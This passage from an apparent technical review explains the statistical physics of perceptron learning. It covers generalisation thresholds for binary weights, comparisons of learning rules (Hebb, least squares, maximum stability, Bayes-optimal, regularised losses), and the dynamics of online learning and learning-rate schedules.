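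The threshold can also be understood in terms of information. The teacher has N binary weights, so identifying it takes N bits. Each label provides at most one bit, so no training set with α below 1 could be enough. The threshold is higher, at 1.245, because the labels are partly predictable from one another and have provided only about 0.8 bits each, on average, by the time the teacher can be identified.

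The last two rows show the other threshold. As s increases, α rises to a maximum of 1.492 and then falls. Above this maximum, which physicists call the spinodal point, the equations have no solution with r below 1, and the poorly generalising state is no longer stable.

### The hard region

Between 1.245 and 1.492 examples per weight, the examples determine the teacher, but known efficient algorithms struggle to find it. Exhaustive search would find it in principle, but a perceptron with 1,000 binary weights has about 10³⁰¹ settings to check.

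The standard efficient method for this problem is approximate message passing (AMP). It estimates each weight's average over the students that fit the examples, and repeatedly uses the examples to revise these estimates. Without prior information about the teacher, AMP settles into the poorly generalising state, even though no student in that state fits the data any longer. Above 1.492 examples per weight, AMP no longer gets stuck there and finds the teacher. Cornacchia and colleagues found a similar gap for three classes, with both thresholds roughly doubled because there are then two independent binary teacher vectors to recover.

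Researchers conjecture that AMP is optimal among first-order methods, a broad class that includes gradient descent. Nobody has proved that every efficient algorithm must fail in the hard region. If they all did fail there, the teacher would be what cryptographers call a one-way function, easy to compute but hard to invert. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) explores this possibility for binary weights with a different output function.

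The binary students are corners of a cube, and the ones that fit the examples are the corners inside the convex version space of the continuous problem. Finding them is difficult partly because they need not be neighbours, so an algorithm that changes a few weights at a time may have to pass through students that misclassify some examples.

Almost all of them are isolated, meaning that each differs from every other solution in at least a fixed fraction of its weights. Gong and Li (2026) proved this for random labels at every α where solutions exist, in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*. The argument is much easier for a teacher's labels. An average count like the one above shows that the teacher is isolated, and typical survivors must be isolated too because the teacher is statistically indistinguishable from a random survivor.

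This makes it surprising that algorithms ever succeed. For random labels, a method by Jo and Lee provably finds solutions up to α = 0.327, although solutions exist up to 0.833. The leading explanation is that algorithms find rare clusters of solutions, which make up an exponentially small fraction of the total. Two results support it. Gong, Huang, Li and Sellke showed in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) that an algorithm whose output changes only slightly when the data change slightly finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.84. Li and Schoenbach proved in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) that this probability goes to zero as N grows for online algorithms, including Jo and Lee's. "Online" here means that the algorithm fixes one weight at a time and cannot change it later, not that it sees one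 example at a time.

Both proofs concern random labels. Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026), in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks*, studied the rare clusters when a teacher supplies the labels. In their replica calculation, the large clusters of perfect students disappear at α ≈ 1.154. Beyond that, any two perfect students are either very close together or far apart, and this gap in distances blocks algorithms whose output changes gradually with the data. So fitting the training set becomes hard before the examples determine the teacher. This value is an estimate, because the simplifying assumption behind it fails for larger groups of students.

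They also found that allowing some training errors partly gets around the obstacle. Above 1.154 the wide region of good students still exists, but its members make some training errors. In simulations, a version of AMP that tolerates errors reached this region throughout the range from 1.249 to 1.492, and the students it found generalised well. In tests with random labels (N = 8,000, 60 data sets), allowing more training errors raised the largest α at which the algorithm succeeded.

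Another approach is to train several linked copies of the student. *Improving Generalization by Permutation Routing Across Model Copies* compares three methods with N = 1,000 and 20 trials each. The baseline is simulated annealing, which changes single weights at random and gradually accepts fewer changes that increase the training error. At α = 1.58 its mean generalisation error was 19.4%. Annealing three copies that attract one another reduced this to 5.4%, and a new method, in which each copy computes its errors using some of the other copies' weights, reached 4.2%.

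The last two figures are each uncertain by more than three percentage points, so the experiment doesn't show that the new method is better than ordinary linked copies. This value of α is also above 1.492, where AMP should already recover the teacher exactly for large N, so the experiment provides little evidence about the hard region. It does show that a common algorithm can do badly even where the problem is theoretically easy.

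### Sudden improvement in other networks

The drop to zero requires a binary student that can represent the teacher exactly. If the teacher's weights were not all equal in size, no binary student would have r = 1, so the student could not jump to a perfect state.

The jump can remain even when training errors are allowed. *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, an early analysis by Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, found a jump to perfect generalisation at every training temperature for perceptrons with binary outputs. With a linear output, the jump occurred only at low temperatures and led to good but imperfect generalisation, after which the error decayed exponentially.

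Jumps can also occur with continuous weights. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* uses continuous weights but makes the output alternate between +1 and −1 as the weighted sum increases. If it alternates quickly enough, learning becomes discontinuous. In one case the overlap jumps from 0.006 to 0.968 at α = 3.21, but the error falls only from 50% to 19%, because the output changes sign so often that even a small angle between student and teacher causes many errors. Schwarze and Hertz (1993), in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, found jumps in networks with many hidden units, for both binary and continuous weights.

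These examples show that a sudden improvement does not require a sudden change in the data or the training method, but they do not show that a jump in a particular network has the same cause. The curves here plot error against the number of examples, so they don't directly explain sudden improvement during training on a fixed data set. Even when the theory applies, an efficient algorithm may need many more examples than the theoretical threshold before it improves. For a two-unit committee machine with binary weights, *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) puts the jump at 1.54 examples per input in principle and 1.99 for AMP.

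Martin and Mahoney used phase transitions of this kind to explain qualitatively why the way deep networks generalise can change sharply. They described a network by only two quantities, the effective amount of data and the noise in training, and warned against broad claims about realistic networks, which have many more interacting settings. Supporting this explanation for a real network would require identifying the two competing states and showing that the better one exists before training can reach it.

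## Choosing a learning rule for a stored set of examples

Practical training methods rarely produce a Gibbs student, and some don't fit every example. The choice of rule greatly affects how many examples are needed. With 1,000 continuous weights and a perceptron teacher that makes no mistakes, Hebb's rule needs about 1.6 million examples to reach an error of 1%, while the best possible prediction needs about 44,000.

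### The Hebb curve without replicas

Hebb's rule multiplies each input by its label and adds up the results:

w = y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_P x_P

The Hebb rule is named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection between two neurons strengthens when both are active together. Horner and Kühn (1996), in *Neural Networks*, derive the rule's learning curve by splitting the student's weight vector w into parts parallel and perpendicular to the teacher's.

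1. Let z = w*·x/√N be the component of an input along the teacher's direction. It is a standard Gaussian variable, and the label is its sign, so the labelled input yx has the component yz = |z|. This is never negative, and its mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The P examples therefore add up to a length of about P√(2/π) along the teacher.
2. The label says nothing about the rest of the input, which is a random vector of length about √N. Multiplying it by +1 or −1 leaves it just as random. The P examples therefore make a random walk at right angles to the teacher, and its typical length is √(PN).
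3. The ratio of the two lengths is the tangent of the angle between student and teacher, tan θ = √(PN)/(P√(2/π)) = √(π/(2α)).

This gives

generalisation error = (1/π) arctan √(π/(2α)), with overlap √(2α/(2α + π))

With 1,000 inputs and 5,000 examples (α = 5), the component of the student's weight vector along the teacher has length 3,989 and the perpendicular component has length 2,236. The angle between student and teacher is 29.3° and the error is 16.3%. With 20,000 examples, the first length quadruples but the second only doubles, so the angle falls to 15.7° and the error to 8.7%. For large α the error is about 0.40/√α. The result is the same if the examples arrive one at a time, because the order of terms doesn't change a sum, as *Dynamics of Supervised Learning with Restricted Training Sets* confirms.

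Hebb's rule also mislabels some of its own training examples. When the student classifies a training input, that input's own term in the sum pushes the answer towards the correct label, while the other terms act as they would on a new input. This push lowers the training error, but it is still 8.9% at α = 5 because the rule doesn't take into account whether the student's answers are right.

### Five rules on the same task

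Least squares chooses the weights that minimise the total squared difference between the label and the weighted sum w·x/√N. It is also called the pseudo-inverse rule, or Adaline after an early learning machine. Its curve follows from splitting the label into two parts:

y = √(2/π) z + remainder

The first part is linear in the input, so a linear fit can learn it. The remainder has variance 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36 and acts as noise, although every label is correct. For α > 1, the standard formula for the error of a linear fit then gives a squared overlap of 2(α − 1)/(2α + π − 4).

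For α < 1, there are more weights than examples, and many students match every label exactly. The pseudo-inverse selects the one with the shortest weight vector, and its squared overlap is 2α(1 − α)/(π − 2α). The error falls to about 33% near α = 0.62, rises back to 50% at α = 1 and then falls again, a pattern that machine learning researchers now call double descent. The error peaks at α = 1 because only one weight vector matches all the labels there, and fitting the part of the labels that is not proportional to the teacher's weighted sum requires very large weights in directions unrelated to the teacher.

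The maximum-stability student is the member of the version space whose hyperplane lies farthest from its nearest training example. It is known in machine learning as the hard-margin support vector machine. Joachim Anlauf and Michael Biehl's AdaTron algorithm finds it.

Bayes-optimal prediction classifies each new input by a majority vote over the whole version space. In the table, r_G is the Gibbs student's overlap, given by the equation derived earlier.

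| Rule | What it optimises | Overlap with the teacher | Error at large α | Overlap at α = 5 | Error at α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebb | Sum of label × weighted sum, at fixed weight length | √(2α/(2α + π)) | 0.40/√α | 0.872 | 16.3% |
| Least squares | Squared difference between label and weighted sum | √(2(α − 1)/(2α + π − 4)), for α > 1 | 0.24/√α | 0.935 | 11.5% |
| Gibbs | Number of training errors, with ties broken at random | r_G | 0.625/α | 0.932 | 11.8% |
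| Maximum stability | Distance to the nearest example | Numerical (equations below) | 0.5005/α | 0.957 | 9.4% |
| Bayes-optimal | Expected error on a new input | √r_G | 0.442/α | 0.965 | 8.4% |

The large-α formulas match those in Schietse's 1996 thesis, *Towards Bayesian learning for the perceptron*, which credits the Hebb curve to Vallet, the least-squares curve to Opper and colleagues, and the Bayes curve to Opper and Haussler. The sources disagree only on maximum stability. Horner and Kühn quote 0.57/α, but the equations below give a coefficient of 0.5005, as do Buhot and colleagues.

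The order in the last column, which is based on powers of α, holds only for large data sets. Hebb's rule has a lower error than the Gibbs student until about α = 2.3, even though it makes training errors and the Gibbs student makes none. At α = 1, the error is 28.6% for Hebb's rule and 33.8% for the Gibbs student, while plain least squares does no better than guessing. Least squares has a lower error than the Gibbs student at α = 5, but at α = 20 its error is 5.5%, compared with 3.1% for the Gibbs student.

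The performance of Hebb's rule also depends on the inputs having no preferred direction. If they are correlated, with covariance matrix C, the average of yx points along Cw* instead of w*, so the student converges to the wrong direction as examples are added. *Generalizing with perceptrons in case of structured phase- and pattern-spaces* finds that Hebb's rule then generally keeps a residual error however large α becomes, while the Gibbs student and the Bayes-optimal prediction still reach zero error. Least squares corrects for the correlations because its solution is the Hebb vector multiplied by the inverse of the inputs' measured covariance matrix.

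### Why Hebb's rule improves so slowly

Bouten, Schietse and Van den Broeck (1995), in *Gradient descent learning in perceptrons*, present a single method for any student that uniquely minimizes a cost function. The method shows how learning rules differ in their use of examples.

Consider the distance of a training example from the student's hyperplane, with a minus sign if the example is on the wrong side. Let t be the distance it would have if the student had trained without it, and λ(t) its distance after training. With s = √(1 − r²), the overlap r satisfies

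1 − r² = α⟨(λ(t) − t)²⟩ and r = α√(2/π) E_u[λ(su) − su]

where the angle brackets average over t for a new input, and u is a standard Gaussian variable. Each rule has its own λ(t), which contains one unknown constant. The two equations determine that constant and r.

Hebb's rule shifts every example by the same amount, λ(t) = t + c. The equations become r = αc√(2/π) and 1 − r² = αc², which reproduce the curve derived above. As r approaches 1, the shift c shrinks as 1/α, so 1 − r² also shrinks as 1/α. The error is proportional to √(1 − r²), so it falls only as 1/√α.

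Maximum stability shifts only the examples that would otherwise lie closer than some distance κ, and moves them to exactly κ. So λ(t) = κ when t is below κ, and λ(t) = t otherwise. Writing H(z) again for the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds z, the equations are

1 − r² = 2α ∫ (κ − t)² H(−rt/s) φ(t) dt, over t < κ

πr/α = √(2π) κ H(−κ/s) + s exp(−κ²/(2s²))

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. At α = 5 the solution is κ = 0.197 and r = 0.957, and about one example in five affects the student's final position. For large α, κ is close to 1/α. Only a fraction of the examples of order 1/α lies that near the hyperplane, and their shifts are also of order 1/α, so the mean squared shift is of order 1/α³. Multiplying by α makes 1 − r² of order 1/α², and the error falls as 1/α.

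The same difference appears in locating a boundary on a line from n random, correctly labelled points. The gap between the last point on one side and the first on the other shrinks as 1/n. An estimate based on the average position of all the points improves only as 1/√n, because points far from the boundary keep adding noise. Hebb's rule averages, and so in effect does least squares, which fits every weighted sum to +1 or −1 and penalises an example even for lying too far on the correct side. Least squares is better only by a constant factor. Its noise has variance 0.36 instead of 1, which multiplies the error by √0.36 = 0.60 and gives a coefficient of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for Hebb's rule.

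### Why averaging beats a random choice

When the perceptron is large, the students in the version space have weighted sums on a new input that follow a Gaussian distribution around the weighted sum of their average, the centre of mass. More than half of the students therefore agree with the centre of mass, so this single perceptron gives the same output as the majority vote. Watkin (1993) concluded in *Optimal Learning with a Neural Network* that an optimally trained perceptron may learn a linearly separable rule as well as any possible network. Horner and Kühn say instead that a simple perceptron cannot implement the Bayes-optimal classifier. This is fair for a small network, where the vote can differ from the centre of mass on some inputs, but not for the large-N limit.

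The overlap between the centre of mass and the teacher follows from the Nishimori condition, which makes the teacher a random point in the version space. If the teacher and all students have length 1, the centre of mass has a component r_G along the teacher. Its squared length is the average overlap between two random students, which is also r_G because the teacher is statistically equivalent to a random student. The cosine of its angle with the teacher is therefore r_G/√r_G = √r_G.

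The centre of mass has a lower error than the Gibbs student because it is closer to the teacher. The teacher and the Gibbs student each deviate from the centre of mass, independently and by the same typical amount. The squared distance between them, 2(1 − r_G), includes both deviations, while the squared distance from the centre of mass to the teacher, 1 − r_G, includes only the teacher's. At small angles the error is proportional to distance, so averaging reduces it by a factor of √2, from 0.625/α to 0.442/α. The same factor appears with noisy examples, under certain assumptions, in *Calculation of the learning curve of Bayes optimal classification algorithm* (1991).

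The centre of mass is hard to compute by sampling because it takes many random members of the version space. Buhot and colleagues instead minimise a cost function designed to have its minimum at a student with the Bayes-optimal error. The cost of an example grows without limit as it approaches the hyperplane from the correct side, so the resulting student makes no training errors. Ordinary gradient descent works once a cruder method has found a student with no training errors to start from. The function has to be recalculated for each α, and its range narrows as α grows, so that only examples close to the hyperplane influence the student.

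They also found that this student lies near the edge of the version space. Some training examples are arbitrarily close to its hyperplane, whereas all of them are at least κ from the maximum-stability student's hyperplane. The version space must therefore be far from spherical, and its centre of mass is not the point farthest from its walls, so maximising the margin is a good strategy here but not the best one.

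### Regularised losses

Practitioners usually train a linear classifier by minimising a loss function plus a penalty on large weights. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, calculated the error of such students with a perceptron teacher. Writing h = w·x/√N for the student's weighted sum, the three losses per example were

- square: ½(y − h)²
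- logistic: ln(1 + exp(−yh))
- hinge: max(0, 1 − yh)

and the penalty was λ(w·w)/2. Here λ is the regularisation strength, not the distance λ(t) used above, and the length of w is free. They proved the formulas that physicists had obtained with replicas, using an inequality for Gaussian processes. Simulations with 1,000 inputs, averaged over 20 data sets, matched the theory so closely that the error bars were barely visible.

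With the best λ for each α, logistic regression came within about 0.001 percentage points of the Bayes-optimal error. The tuned hinge loss was barely better than maximum stability. As λ goes to zero, both losses give the maximum-stability student. The best λ shrinks as the data set grows, and if λ is kept fixed, the error no longer decays as 1/α, so a value tuned on a small data set is a poor choice for a much larger one.

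For square loss with a penalty, known as ridge regression, the best λ is by contrast about 0.5708 at every α. Aubin and colleagues found this value numerically and then partly confirmed it by analysis. It equals π/2 − 1, which is the variance of the remainder divided by the variance of the linear part of the label. The best λ does not depend on the number of examples because neither variance does.

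The penalty removes the peak at α = 1, and treating the remainder as noise gives an error of 25.7% there, against 25.4% for Bayes. Ridge regression falls well short of the Bayes-optimal error only on larger data sets, although Aubin and colleagues describe it as never coming close. At α = 5 its error is 11.3%, against 8.4% for Bayes, and for large α its error decays as 0.24/√α with or without the penalty.

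Aubin and colleagues contrast the fast decay of error under the other losses with guarantees from learning theory. Bounds that hold for all weight vectors at once fall only as 1/√α, and this rate cannot be improved, because some weight vectors in this task have a gap that large between training and generalisation error. A standard bound based on the margin grows as √α, because the margin shrinks so quickly. But the comparison leaves out the classical d/P bound, which already gives nearly the 1/α rate for students that fit every example. The exact calculation adds the constant, which can be used to choose between rules that share the same rate.

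The near-perfect result for logistic regression depends on choosing λ using the true generalisation error. A practitioner would have to estimate that error from held-out examples, and Aubin and colleagues say that more realistic tests would be preferable.

### More than two classes

Cornacchia and colleagues extended the comparison to a teacher with k weight vectors, one for each class. The teacher labels each example with the class whose vector gives the largest weighted sum, so a hyperplane separates each pair of classes and a perfect student still exists. With two classes, this reduces to the ordinary perceptron. With more, a (k − 1) × (k − 1) matrix of overlaps replaces the single number r. The method stays the same, but the equations are harder to solve.

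For three classes and Gaussian teacher weights, cross-entropy (the multi-class version of the logistic loss) with a tuned penalty was again close to Bayes-optimal, while the square loss stayed clearly worse than Bayes-optimal however it was tuned. In simulations with 1,000 inputs and 250 data sets for each setting, the best λ was near 0.01 for cross-entropy and near 1 for the square loss, and it varied little over the training set sizes tested. Approximate message passing reached the Bayes-optimal error, in a time that grows as the square of the number of inputs.

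As before, the Bayes-optimal error decays as 1/α, and a fixed penalty slows the decay to 1/√α. It is an open question whether a tuned penalty restores the 1/α rate for three or more classes.

### Which rankings need a perfect student

The Gibbs student and the maximum-stability student, as defined here, exist only if some perceptron fits every training example. Their advantage over least squares at large α therefore requires zero training error to be possible. So does the 1/α rate, which comes from relying on the few examples nearest the boundary. Hebb's rule and least squares produce a student for any labels. Their derivations use only the correlation between the label and the teacher's weighted sum, so the advantage of least squares over Hebb's rule at large α does not require separable data.

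A learning rule can benefit from the training set being linearly separable even if it doesn't reach zero training error. Buhot and colleagues point out that some cost functions give a lower generalisation error than maximum stability, although the students trained with them mislabel part of the training set.

The regularised losses can also be trained on data that no hyperplane separates, but they are not guaranteed to be near-optimal there. Aubin and colleagues found that logistic regression performed very poorly on a teacher they call the "rectangle door", whose labels are not linearly separable.

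## Choosing a learning rule for examples seen once

An online student adjusts its weights after each example and never sees it again. It needs to store only N weights, whereas a batch student stores all P inputs. Each step uses one new example, so α = P/N measures both the amount of data and the training time. With 1,000 weights and a noiseless perceptron teacher, the best online rule needs about 88,000 examples to reach an error of 1%, twice as many as the best batch prediction needs. With a poorly chosen learning rate, an online student can need more than 20 million.

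### Two equations of motion

Let h = w·x/√N be the student's weighted sum for a new input, z = w*·x/√N the teacher's, and y = sign(z) the label. Most online rules move the weights along the input:

w → w + (η/√N) F y x

The learning rate η sets the overall step size. Rules differ in the function F, which may depend on h, y and the student's length.

The teacher keeps its standard length, but the student's length now changes during training. Two quantities describe the student: its length L = √(w·w/N) and its projection onto the teacher, R = w·w*/N. The overlap is r = R/L, and the generalisation error is still ε = arccos(r)/π. Mace and Coolen derive how L and R change in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of the Dynamics of Learning in Perceptrons*.

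1. Take the inner product of the update with w*. Since yz = |z|, one example raises R by ηF|z|/N.
2. Square the update. Since x·x = N, one example changes L² by (2ηFyh + η²F²)/N.
3. Both changes are of order 1/N, so L and R barely move during a short run of examples. Over such a run, the sum of the changes is close to its average.

In the limit of large N this gives

dR/dα = η⟨F|z|⟩

dL²/dα = 2η⟨Fyh⟩ + η²⟨F²⟩

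where the angle brackets now denote an average over new inputs. Mace and Coolen admit that step 3 is not entirely satisfactory, because h is a sum of N terms that all change slightly. A more careful argument later in their paper gives the same equations.

The averages are over inputs with N components, but the teacher's output depends on the input only through the projection z, and F depends on it only through h and y. Everything inside the brackets is therefore a function of h and z, which are jointly Gaussian with variances L² and 1 and covariance R. The averages depend only on L and R, so the two equations form a closed system.

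This step does not require a linearly separable rule. Rae, Sollich and Coolen allow, in *On-Line Learning with Restricted Training Sets*, any teacher whose average output is a function of z. This includes noisy teachers and non-monotonic ones, whose label changes sign more than once as z increases.

### Three rules at a constant learning rate

**Hebb's rule** corrects the weights by the same amount after every example, so F = 1. The equations become

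dR/dα = η√(2/π) and dL²/dα = 2ηR√(2/π) + η²

For a student that starts with all weights at zero, they reproduce the Hebb curve for a stored data set.

**The perceptron rule** makes the same correction, but only after a mistake. F is 1 if the student's answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, which gives

dR/dα = η(1 − r)/√(2π) and dL²/dα = −2ηL(1 − r)/√(2π) + η²ε

**The online AdaTron rule** also corrects only mistakes, but by an amount proportional to how confident the student was, F = |h|. It shares its name with the algorithm for finding the maximum-stability student, but a single pass through the data does not find that student. Its corrections scale with L, so the length drops out and one equation is enough:

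dε/dα = −(η/π²) sin²(πε) + (η²/2π²)[πε cot(πε) − cos²(πε)]

In all three cases, the terms proportional to η describe the average effect of the corrections, and the η² terms come from their random parts. The balance between these terms determines how fast the error falls.

A student with L = 1 and R = 0 is guessing, so its overlap r is 0 and its error ε is 0.5. The perceptron rule with η = 1 then gives dR/dα = 0.399 and dL²/dα = −0.798 + 0.5 = −0.298. With N = 1,000, the first 100 examples increase α by 0.1. R rises to about 0.040 and L² falls to about 0.970, which gives an overlap of 0.041 and an error of 48.7%. Repeating this calculation in small steps produces the first four columns of the table. The last two columns show the other rules from the same start.

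| α | Length L (perceptron rule) | Overlap r (perceptron rule) | Error, perceptron rule | Error, Hebb | Error, AdaTron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.357 | 38.4% | 33.6% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.850 | 17.7% | 17.5% | 21.6% |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.924 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.9% |
| 20 | 1.33 | 0.952 | 9.9% | 8.9% | 7.0% |

The perceptron rule needs about 19,600 examples (α ≈ 19.6) to reach an error of 10%, Hebb's rule about 15,800, and AdaTron about 13,500. All three have nearly the same error at α = 10. AdaTron outperforms Hebb's rule only after about that point, so someone who compared the two at 5,000 examples would choose the wrong one for a long training run.

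Mace and Coolen simulated all three rules from this starting point with N = 1,000 and a random teacher. On their graphs, the simulated errors lie almost exactly on the theoretical curves, both early in training and in the final decay.

Other students started at an error of about 2.5%, again with L = 1. Their error first rose under Hebb's rule and the perceptron rule, because both rules make corrections of a fixed size, which turn a short weight vector through a large angle. AdaTron avoided this because its corrections are proportional to L. For the other two rules, the learning rate therefore has to be judged relative to the length of the student's weight vector, as η/L.

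This ratio also explains why the error decays surprisingly slowly under the perceptron rule. For large α it falls only as 0.28/α^(1/3), compared with 0.40/√α for Hebb's rule. Hebb's rule adds to the weights after every example, so L grows in proportion to α and the relative steps shrink quickly. The perceptron rule makes fewer corrections as the student improves. Barkai, Seung and Sompolinsky, in *On-line Learning of Dichotomies*, point out that L then grows only as α^(1/3), so the relative steps stay large and keep disturbing the student's direction. Under the perceptron rule, a student with 1,000 weights would need about 21.5 million examples to reach an error of 1%.

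### Lowering the learning rate

Barkai and colleagues removed the effect of the student's length by rescaling it to L = 1 after every step. With a constant learning rate η, the perceptron rule then stops improving at an error of about 0.127η. A rate of 0.1 leaves an error of about 1.3% however many examples are used, even though a student with zero error exists. The rate has to fall during training for the error to reach zero.

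If η falls faster than 1/α, the student stops moving before it reaches the teacher. If it falls more slowly, the error shrinks only as fast as η does. The best choice is η = c√(2π)/α, where c is a constant. For c above 1, the error for large α is

ε ≈ c²/(π(c − 1)α)

This is smallest at c = 2, where ε ≈ 1.27/α. Barkai and colleagues confirmed this decay in a simulation with only 50 weights.

Someone choosing c by trial and error should start with a value that is too high rather than too low. At c = 3 the coefficient rises only from 1.27 to 1.43, but below c = 1 the error decays as α^(−c). At c = 0.5 the error falls only as 1/√α, which loses much of the schedule's benefit.

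Mace and Coolen found the best rate at every moment, by choosing the η that makes the error fall fastest. For the perceptron rule, this gives an exact relation between the error and the number of examples. For a student that starts by guessing, it is

α = 2[πε + sin(πε)cos(πε)]/sin²(πε) − π

The student reaches 10% error at α = 9.6, about half the examples it needs at a constant learning rate of 1, and 1% error at α = 124.

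The best schedule depends on the current error, which the student cannot measure directly. But the equations give the expected error at each α, so a theorist can calculate the whole schedule before training begins. This works only if the real data match the model.

For Hebb's rule, an optimised learning-rate schedule does no better than a constant rate when the weights start at zero, because L then grows so that η/L is optimal at every step.

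### The best online rule

Mace and Coolen then optimised the whole function F instead of only the rate. Let θ = πε be the current angle between student and teacher, and let κ = yh/(L tan θ), which is negative when the student is wrong. The optimal correction is

ηF = L tan θ × φ(κ)/H(−κ)

where φ and H are again the standard Gaussian density and tail probability.

At the start of training, κ is close to zero for nearly every example, so the correction is almost the same for all of them, as in Hebb's rule. Near the end, the correction is almost zero for a confident correct answer and close to |h| for a confident mistake, as in the AdaTron rule with η = 1. The optimal rule still does better than AdaTron at that stage because it makes corrections for inputs very close to the student's hyperplane even when the answer is right, and those inputs matter most once the angle is small.

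| Rule | Error at large α, constant η | Error at large α, best schedule | Examples for 1% error with best schedule, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebb | 0.40/√α | 0.40/√α | 1.6 million |
| Perceptron | 0.28/α^(1/3) | 1.27/α | 124,000 |
| AdaTron | 3/(η(3 − η)α), for η below 3 | 1.33/α | 131,000 |
| Best online rule | – | 0.883/α | 88,000 |

AdaTron achieves the optimal decay of 1.33/α with a constant learning rate of η = 1.5. This makes AdaTron a sensible choice when there is no good way to set a schedule, but it fails completely if η is 3 or more.

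No method can achieve an error below about 0.44/α, the error of the Bayes-optimal batch prediction. Learning online therefore takes twice as many examples to reach the same error, but the error still falls as 1/α. The scheduled perceptron rule also needs about twice as many examples as the Gibbs student, whose error is 0.625/α. An online student keeps only its current weights, so it cannot reconsider an early example in the light of later ones. This limit does not affect Hebb's rule, which never reconsiders examples.

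In Mace and Coolen's table of "batch" rules, the perceptron rule's error falls exponentially with training time. Each batch step averages over an unlimited training set, so this result does not show how error falls with the number of examples and does not contradict this limit.

### Learning from rewards instead of labels

Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The RL Perceptron*, used the same two quantities to study reinforcement learning, in which a student learns from rewards without being told the right answers. Their student makes T yes-or-no decisions in a row, which together form an episode. In the basic version, it receives a reward only if all T decisions match the teacher's, and may receive a penalty otherwise. After an episode, the update multiplies each input by the student's own output and by the reward or penalty, then adds the result to the weights.

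Let η₁ and η₂ be the learning rates for rewards and penalties, and let p = 1 − ε be the chance that one decision is right. With α now counting episodes per weight, the equation for R is

dR/dα = (η₁ + η₂)(1 + r)p^(T−1)/√(2π) − η₂r√(2/π)

For single decisions with no reward and a penalty for mistakes (T = 1 and η₁ = 0), this reduces to the perceptron rule's equation, dR/dα = η₂(1 − r)/√(2π). Supervised learning with two labels is therefore a special case, because a student who is told it was wrong can infer the right answer. In longer episodes, the student can't tell from a failure which decision was wrong.

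A guessing student has p = 1/2, so with T = 13 decisions per episode and no penalty, the factor p^(T−1) makes R initially grow 4,096 times more slowly per episode than it does per example under the perceptron rule. The learning curve begins with a long plateau, which the supervised perceptron does not have, and then rises rapidly.

Penalties help the student leave the plateau because they let it learn from failed episodes too. But large penalties can create a second stable state with a high error. For T = 13 and a student of fixed length, Patel and colleagues found a range of penalties in which both a good and a bad state are stable, and a random start almost always leads to the bad one. Learning also becomes slower close to this range, so a penalty can delay learning instead of speeding it up.

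Rewarding episodes with a few mistakes shortens the plateau too, but it also rewards some wrong decisions, so the final student is worse. Patel and colleagues tested this trade-off in a modified version of the video game Bossfight, where a one-layer network had to survive for 100 steps by moving left or right. Networks trained with four lives learned faster at first, but those trained with one life eventually did better when both were tested with one life. A deeper network playing Pong showed a similar trade-off.

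These experiments support the qualitative prediction but not the equations. In the model, the student's decisions do not affect later inputs, whereas in most reinforcement learning problems they do. The model therefore isolates the difficulty of learning from sparse feedback and leaves out that of planning ahead.

### When two quantities are not enough

The equations also assume that the inputs average to zero. *Non-Deterministic Learning Dynamics in Large Neural Networks due to Structural Data Bias* (Rae, Heimel and Coolen, 2000) gives every input component the same non-zero mean. The dynamics then depend on a third quantity, the student's projection onto the mean input. A single example can change this projection by an amount that does not shrink as N grows, so the error keeps fluctuating even in an infinitely large network.

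Under the perceptron rule, the error still falls with the same power of α. Hebb's rule fails because the student's weights align with the mean input instead of the teacher's weights. Subtracting the mean would avoid the problem, but the mean is not available to an online student before the examples arrive.

Fluctuations can also be decisive when the average equations predict no progress. *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) studies a student trained on squared error when the teacher's output f(z) has no linear correlation with z, as with f(z) = z². In the limit of large N, a student that starts at random keeps an overlap of zero with the teacher, and any movement is visible only when the overlap is multiplied by √N.

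Rangriz proved that this magnified overlap follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a force proportional to the distance from zero. If f(z) also has no quadratic component, the force pulls the overlap back towards zero once the student's length has settled. If f(z) has a quadratic component, the force can point towards zero or away from it. For f(z) = z², the direction depends on the learning rate and the noise.

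The theorem does not cover the three rules above. A perceptron teacher's label correlates with z, with ⟨yz⟩ = √(2/π), so the average equations already move the student away from zero overlap.

A more common difficulty arises when the student reuses examples. Suppose it draws each example at random from a stored set of P = αN, and let t be the number of updates divided by N. Under Hebb's rule, each use of an example adds ηy to the student's weighted sum on that example. By time t, the student has used each example t/α times on average, but some more often than others. Its weighted sums on the training inputs are therefore no longer Gaussian, and the sums for examples with different labels move apart.

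On new inputs, the weighted sums are still Gaussian and the arccosine formula still holds. But the averages in the equations of motion are now taken over the training inputs, and L and R no longer determine them. Mace and Coolen state that no finite set of such quantities would determine them.

Hebb's rule is an exception because its corrections do not depend on the student's answers. Rae, Sollich and Coolen solved it exactly. For correct labels, no weight decay and a start at R = 0 with length L₀, their solution becomes

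R = ηt√(2/π) and L² = L₀² + η²t + η²t²(1/α + 2/π)

The term t²/α comes from reusing examples. With five stored examples per weight, η = 1 and L₀ = 1, the error is 17.9% at t = 20, compared with 8.9% for a student that has seen only new examples. Further training on the stored examples lowers the 17.9% error to 16.3%, the error of Hebb's rule on the same set.

For other rules, Mace and Coolen describe two replacements. One, the generating-functional method, averages over all possible training histories. It gives exact equations relating the student's weights at different times, but these are very hard to solve. When Mace and Coolen wrote, researchers had done the calculation only for binary weights.

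Dynamical replica theory instead tracks the entire joint distribution of h and z on the training set, together with L and R. It assumes that the current values of these quantities determine how they change, and uses the replica method at every time step to average over training sets. Mace and Coolen expected the result to be either exact or a good approximation, especially early in training. Solving the equations for long training times took too much computing power.

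## Testing whether a target is linearly separable

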